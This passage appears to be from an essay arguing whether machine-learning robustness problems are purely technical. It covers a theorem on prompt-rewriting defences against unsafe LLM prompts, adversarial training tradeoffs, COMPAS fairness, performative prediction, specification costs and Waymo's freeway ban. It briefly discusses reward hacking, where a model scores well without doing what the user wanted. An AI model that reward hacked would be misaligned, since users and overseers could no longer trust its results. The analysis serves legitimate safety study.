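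Their experiments add little. The researchers gave harm scores to 82 types of prompt for an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 66 were unsafe. A simulated wrapper that did nothing necessarily left all 66 unsafe. A smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of improvement left 68 unsafe, including the three for which the theorem predicted this. A wrapper that could make large jumps left none unsafe, which the theorem allows because such a wrapper isn't continuous. A computer has checked the proofs, so the mathematics is very probably sound, but that is no evidence that real prompts and defences satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

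The most doubtful assumption is that one can move smoothly from one prompt to another. Text consists of separate symbols, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample with only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that leaves the safe prompt alone and replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties.

They reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through the scores of real prompts, and that the theorem holds for every such surface. This is true, but the point that the wrapper fails to fix may lie between real prompts. If one prompt scores 0.4 and the next 0.6, the surface crosses 0.5 between them, where no user can type anything, so what the wrapper does there affects no one.

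They also prove a version for separate symbols that doesn't rely on continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every result safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a failure, because a wrapper that replaces every harmful request with a question about the weather does the same thing whenever a harmless user asks that question. Bhatt and colleagues agree that such a defence works by losing information.

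A complete defence of this kind is therefore mathematically possible for text, and it is simple to describe. But its builder must first identify the harmful prompts, and the theorem assumes this ability by giving every prompt a score. Bhatt and colleagues also list many defences that the theorem doesn't cover, including better training, changes to the model itself, strict blocklists, filters on the model's answers and human review.

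## Whether the problems are purely technical

The theorem about prompt-rewriting wrappers assumes that every prompt has a harm score and that any prompt scoring below 0.5 is safe. In a real product, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and a hospital and a school may decide differently. The claim that robustness problems are purely technical implies that solving them requires no decisions about values, goals or institutions.

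### Deciding what counts as a failure

Suppose a network estimates the probability of pneumonia from each X-ray as well as anyone could. A hospital still has to decide which patients to call back. If missing a case does m times as much harm as a false alarm, calling back a patient whose probability is p does less expected harm when

pm > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + m)

A hospital that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm should call back every patient whose probability of disease is above 5%. One that considers it four times as bad should call back only those above 20%. The first hospital would call back a patient with a 10% probability and the second wouldn't, and more training data wouldn't show which was right.

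In philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk holds that anyone who accepts a conclusion on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad the mistake would be. Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* describes how the philosopher Justin Biddle applied the argument to tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The developers have to choose which population to collect data on, which features to use and which kind of error to reduce, and each option carries its own risks. Choices like these determine which changes a system has to withstand and how much error people will tolerate, and any claim that a system is robust has to specify both.

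With X-rays, developers might be able to report only the probability and leave the value judgement to the user. But a driverless car can't ask its passenger whether a 3% chance that the shape ahead is a child is enough reason to brake, so its developers have to decide beforehand. The reported probability also depends on earlier choices, such as whose X-rays to include in training.

A better reply is that a machine hasn't failed just because people have to choose its goal. People had to decide how much weight a bridge should carry and how rare collapses should be, and engineers still learned to build dependable bridges. This reply concedes that the problems aren't purely technical, but makes the more plausible claim that the rest is engineering once somebody has chosen the goal.

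Civil aviation rules, for example, allow a fault that causes only slight discomfort or slightly more work for the crew to occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours, and they require more serious faults to be rarer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, turns such a limit into a requirement for a neural network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. An earlier safety assessment had allowed missed signs to cause a failure on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai assumes that an average four-hour flight passes two signs, and so halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs.

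The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Suppose the system needs six detections, and that the network misses the sign in each image independently. (The six and the miss rates that follow are invented for illustration.) If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000, which is within the limit. If it misses the sign in 15%, the system overlooks about one in 1,500, which is too many. An engineer can now work on the miss rate without deciding how much discomfort passengers should accept.

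The calculation is less secure than it looks, because fog would affect all 12 images at once. The limit is also lenient only because the pilot is still responsible for spotting the signs and the system just gives a warning. If an airline relied on the network alone to stop the aircraft, the limit would probably have to be much stricter, so a decision about staffing changes the technical requirement. Pai adds that existing guidance in aviation, the industry optimists like to cite, doesn't explain how to derive such requirements for machine learning.

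### Demands that conflict

A developer who doesn't know which changes matter might make a system ignore as many as possible, to be safe. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how this can cause errors. In adversarial training, the developer sets a limit, ε, on how much each pixel may change. If ε is too small, harmless changes just beyond it may still fool the classifier. If ε is too large, the permitted changes include some that actually turn a 3 into a 5, and a classifier that ignores them gives the wrong answer.

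The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar picture of a different digit and altered the original to look more like it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. The researchers then asked 40 people to label altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of the people who saw an altered digit agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

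They showed the same pictures to a network whose designers had proved that it would correctly label at least 87% of the standard test digits after any change within the 0.4 limit. On the program's pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but under its definition the original label was correct even when the changed picture showed something else.

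An ordinary network with no defence agreed with people on 51% of the program's pictures that had changed people's minds, compared with 8 to 27% for five defended networks. The samples are small, and some of the defences were not meant for changes this large, but the pattern was similar at a limit of 0.3.

A network can pass the usual robustness test by relying on a feature that is too stable. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a picture in this collection of digits shows an 8, and it survives changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

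This conflict arises because a crude measure of change does not match what people want. People can ignore noise and still notice when a 3 becomes a 5, so the two demands are compatible. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of similarity that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, so the problem is difficult but still technical.

Other conflicts remain no matter how well developers understand what people want. Ratti describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that defendants with the same risk rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The table uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people to show how both claims can be true.

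| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People with a high-risk label | 750 | 250 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 60% | 14% |

The labels mean the same in both groups, as the company said of its ratings. But someone who won't reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high-risk label in Group A as in the other group, the kind of disparity ProPublica complained about. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no tool can fully satisfy both standards. Better predictions would reduce the conflict, and perfect ones would remove it, but until then somebody has to decide which people should bear more of the errors.

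Ratti thinks this debate overlooks a deeper problem. Using such tools means assuming that the future will resemble the past, which he considers harmless in genetics but not in a courtroom. A defendant may regret what he did and plan to live differently, yet the tool's prediction about him is based on what similar people did before. Ratti concludes that people who want to protect a person's freedom to shape the future shouldn't use machine learning in such contexts.

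His objection proves less about machines than he suggests, because a judge who believes a defendant's promises also relies on experience of how such promises turn out. But if he is right, a more accurate tool wouldn't answer his objection, which isn't about accuracy. Whether a court should base sentences on predictions at all is a question about punishment.

### Predictions that change behaviour

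An engineer's calculation of how a bridge will respond to the wind doesn't affect the wind, but a bank's prediction of who will default on a loan can affect who defaults. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) point out that a bank may charge a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. They call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative.

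Suppose that 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add 0.4 points of actual risk. If the bank predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is

6% + 0.4p

The first model, trained on old loans at the lowest rate, predicts 6%. The bank then retrains the model after each round of lending.

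| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Second | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Third | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Fourth | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At 10%, retraining no longer changes the model, because the prediction produces the default rate it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

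One of their examples produces an endless cycle. In terms of loans, suppose the bank demands a guarantor whenever its model puts the chance of default at 50% or more, and that borrowers repay if they have a guarantor and default if they don't. If the model predicts certain default, the bank demands guarantors and everyone repays. After retraining, the model predicts that nobody will default, so the bank drops the requirement. Everyone then defaults, and the next model predicts certain default again. Each model fits the latest data perfectly but gets every prediction wrong in the next round.

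A newer result is more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't influence, such as a borrower's underlying ability to repay. He proves that retraining can then settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if the training procedure adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of size δ, the update in the loan example becomes

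next prediction = (s + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

where s is the default rate at the lowest interest rate and β is the strength of the feedback. The predictions settle if β is less than 1 + δ.

Suppose s is 1% and β is 1.2, so that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 1.2 points of actual risk. Without a penalty, the predictions keep rising. With δ = 0.5, they settle at 3.3%, a third below the actual default rate of 5%. They still rank borrowers correctly by underlying risk if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. If higher interest rates hurt poorer borrowers more, as seems likely, the ranking can also be wrong.

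Hardt also shows that the bank may not need to wait for the predictions to settle. In the table, the prediction rises by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, and the ratio of these changes gives the feedback strength of 0.4. After retraining twice, the bank can therefore calculate that the prediction will settle at 10%. This assumes that the effect is linear and constant over time, but it shows that engineers can do a lot about a distribution that reacts to their system.

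They can't settle what the bank should aim for. At the stable point, the bank correctly predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. If it had kept charging everyone as if the risk were 6%, its predictions would have been too low, but only 8.4% would have defaulted. The bank, and perhaps its regulator, has to choose between more accurate predictions and fewer defaults.

Borrowers may also learn which factors the model uses. Freiesleben and Grote describe a loan model that treated different groups fairly at first, but after a few months charged marginalised groups more because privileged applicants had learned to game it. Retraining could fix this, but the lender would first have to notice the problem and care about it.

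### The cost of saying what is wanted

The choices discussed so far are easy to state, even if they are hard to make, but for many tasks, stating exactly what one wants may be most of the work. Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that only rigorous specifications written by experts can stop models from reward hacking, or earning a good score without doing what the user wanted. He thinks writing such specifications can take far more work than doing the task from an informal description.

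His main evidence comes from chip design. He says "anecdotally" that a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer, and that a ratio of five to one is not unheard of. If costs follow those ratios, an AI system that designed the chip for free would save a quarter of the labour cost in the first case and a sixth in the second.

Kruer regards mathematics as the best case for AI because a theorem states exactly what to prove, and a program can check the proof. Most work has no such statement. The main alternative is human review, but people can't keep up with everything a model produces, and Kruer notes that even expert reviewers have let harmful code into widely used software.

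This is one engineer's essay, and the staffing figures combine two jobs. Validation engineers check whether a design meets its specification, and AI may help with that as much as with the design itself. Chips are also an extreme case, because a company can't easily correct a fault in hardware it has already sold. A firm that makes restaurant menus has much less reason to write a formal specification.

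People also often cope with vague instructions. A customer who asks a builder for a new kitchen doesn't specify that the doors should open. If models become better at working out what people mean, users will need to specify less, and that would be ordinary technical progress. But users will still have to check whether the model understood them, which is hardest in the unusual cases where misunderstandings are most likely. Kruer's argument is therefore a reason to expect slow and expensive progress in some fields, but it doesn't show that the remaining work isn't technical, because writing a good specification is itself a technical skill.

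### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers a good test of whether engineers can make a learned system dependable once others have set the standard. It runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its latest published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the main figures:

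| | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Crashes with injuries between vehicles at intersections, over the whole distance | 15 | about 404 |

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Over the whole distance, the rates imply about 180 crashes with injuries instead of about 1,020, and intersections account for almost half of the difference. The system seems to have become good at handling intersections, one of the most dangerous parts of city driving.

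These are Waymo's own figures. They compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer but makes the figures weak evidence about places where Waymo doesn't operate. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) similarly say that the data reflect limited operating conditions.

The total number of crashes can rise even as the rate per mile falls, if cars drive more miles. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most were minor, and many happened while the Waymo was stopped.

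Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports that remote staff can step in when a vehicle has a problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told her that the system is "highly automated" but has many human components behind the scenes. The safety record therefore reflects both the software and the staff, and nobody can separate their contributions without knowing how often the staff step in and what would have happened if they hadn't. Reimer also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by earlier versions.

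The record on freeways is worse. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and returned to freeways from late July. In early November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

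On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Freedom Bunker reports that the June recall filing attributed the failure to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault is a conflict between two sensible demands, to avoid hazards and to stay out of closed lanes. Human drivers usually manage both, so better software can probably resolve this conflict, like the one with the digits.

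Another case looks more like a missing specification. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled. When passing traffic hid the officer and the junction looked clear, it moved forward and hit another vehicle. A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, but this rule is easy to leave out of a list of requirements. Waymo says it has since updated the software on its cars.

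Waymo has therefore responded to its failures with both engineering and limits on where its cars drive. Engineering has probably made injuries at intersections much rarer, though remote staff and careful choice of routes may have helped. Waymo has changed its software to deal with hand signals, but it will take time to find out whether that worked. It also changed its software to fix the construction-zone problem, but within months cars were entering closed lanes again, and Waymo now prevents this by keeping driverless cars off freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

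One view from system safety is that robustness failures like these reflect a badly defined operating domain. Safety engineers write down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, which Pai calls its operational design domain, and judge the system by how often it fails within them. If the description leaves out flooded streets, a car that drives into one is outside its domain and should not have been there. The retinal scanner in Thailand fits this account well, since its developers designed it for sharper images than the clinics could supply.

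The weakness of this view is that narrowing the domain removes the need for robustness only if somebody or something can easily detect when the system leaves it. A map shows where the freeways are, so "no freeways" is an easy rule to follow. "No construction zones" is much harder, because roadworks can appear overnight and a car has to recognise them, which Waymo's cars failed to do. This may be why Waymo had to give up whole freeways to avoid a few closed lanes.

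The ban also shows that whether driverless cars are safe enough depends on which risks people will tolerate, which the crash data don't determine. By its own figures, Waymo has a far better average record than human drivers, but the DMV was concerned about construction workers, who gain nothing from fewer crashes at intersections. Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

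The DMV says the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, so someone will have to decide how much evidence is enough. AutoSpies reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or about one every 4.6 days. If Waymo drove as much on freeways as before, two weeks without an incident would be good evidence, by the rule of three, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth would take about four and a half months without one. Both figures assume that incidents are independent, but three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they aren't, so the test may need to be longer. Engineers can calculate how long each standard would take to meet, but the DMV has to choose one on behalf of road workers.
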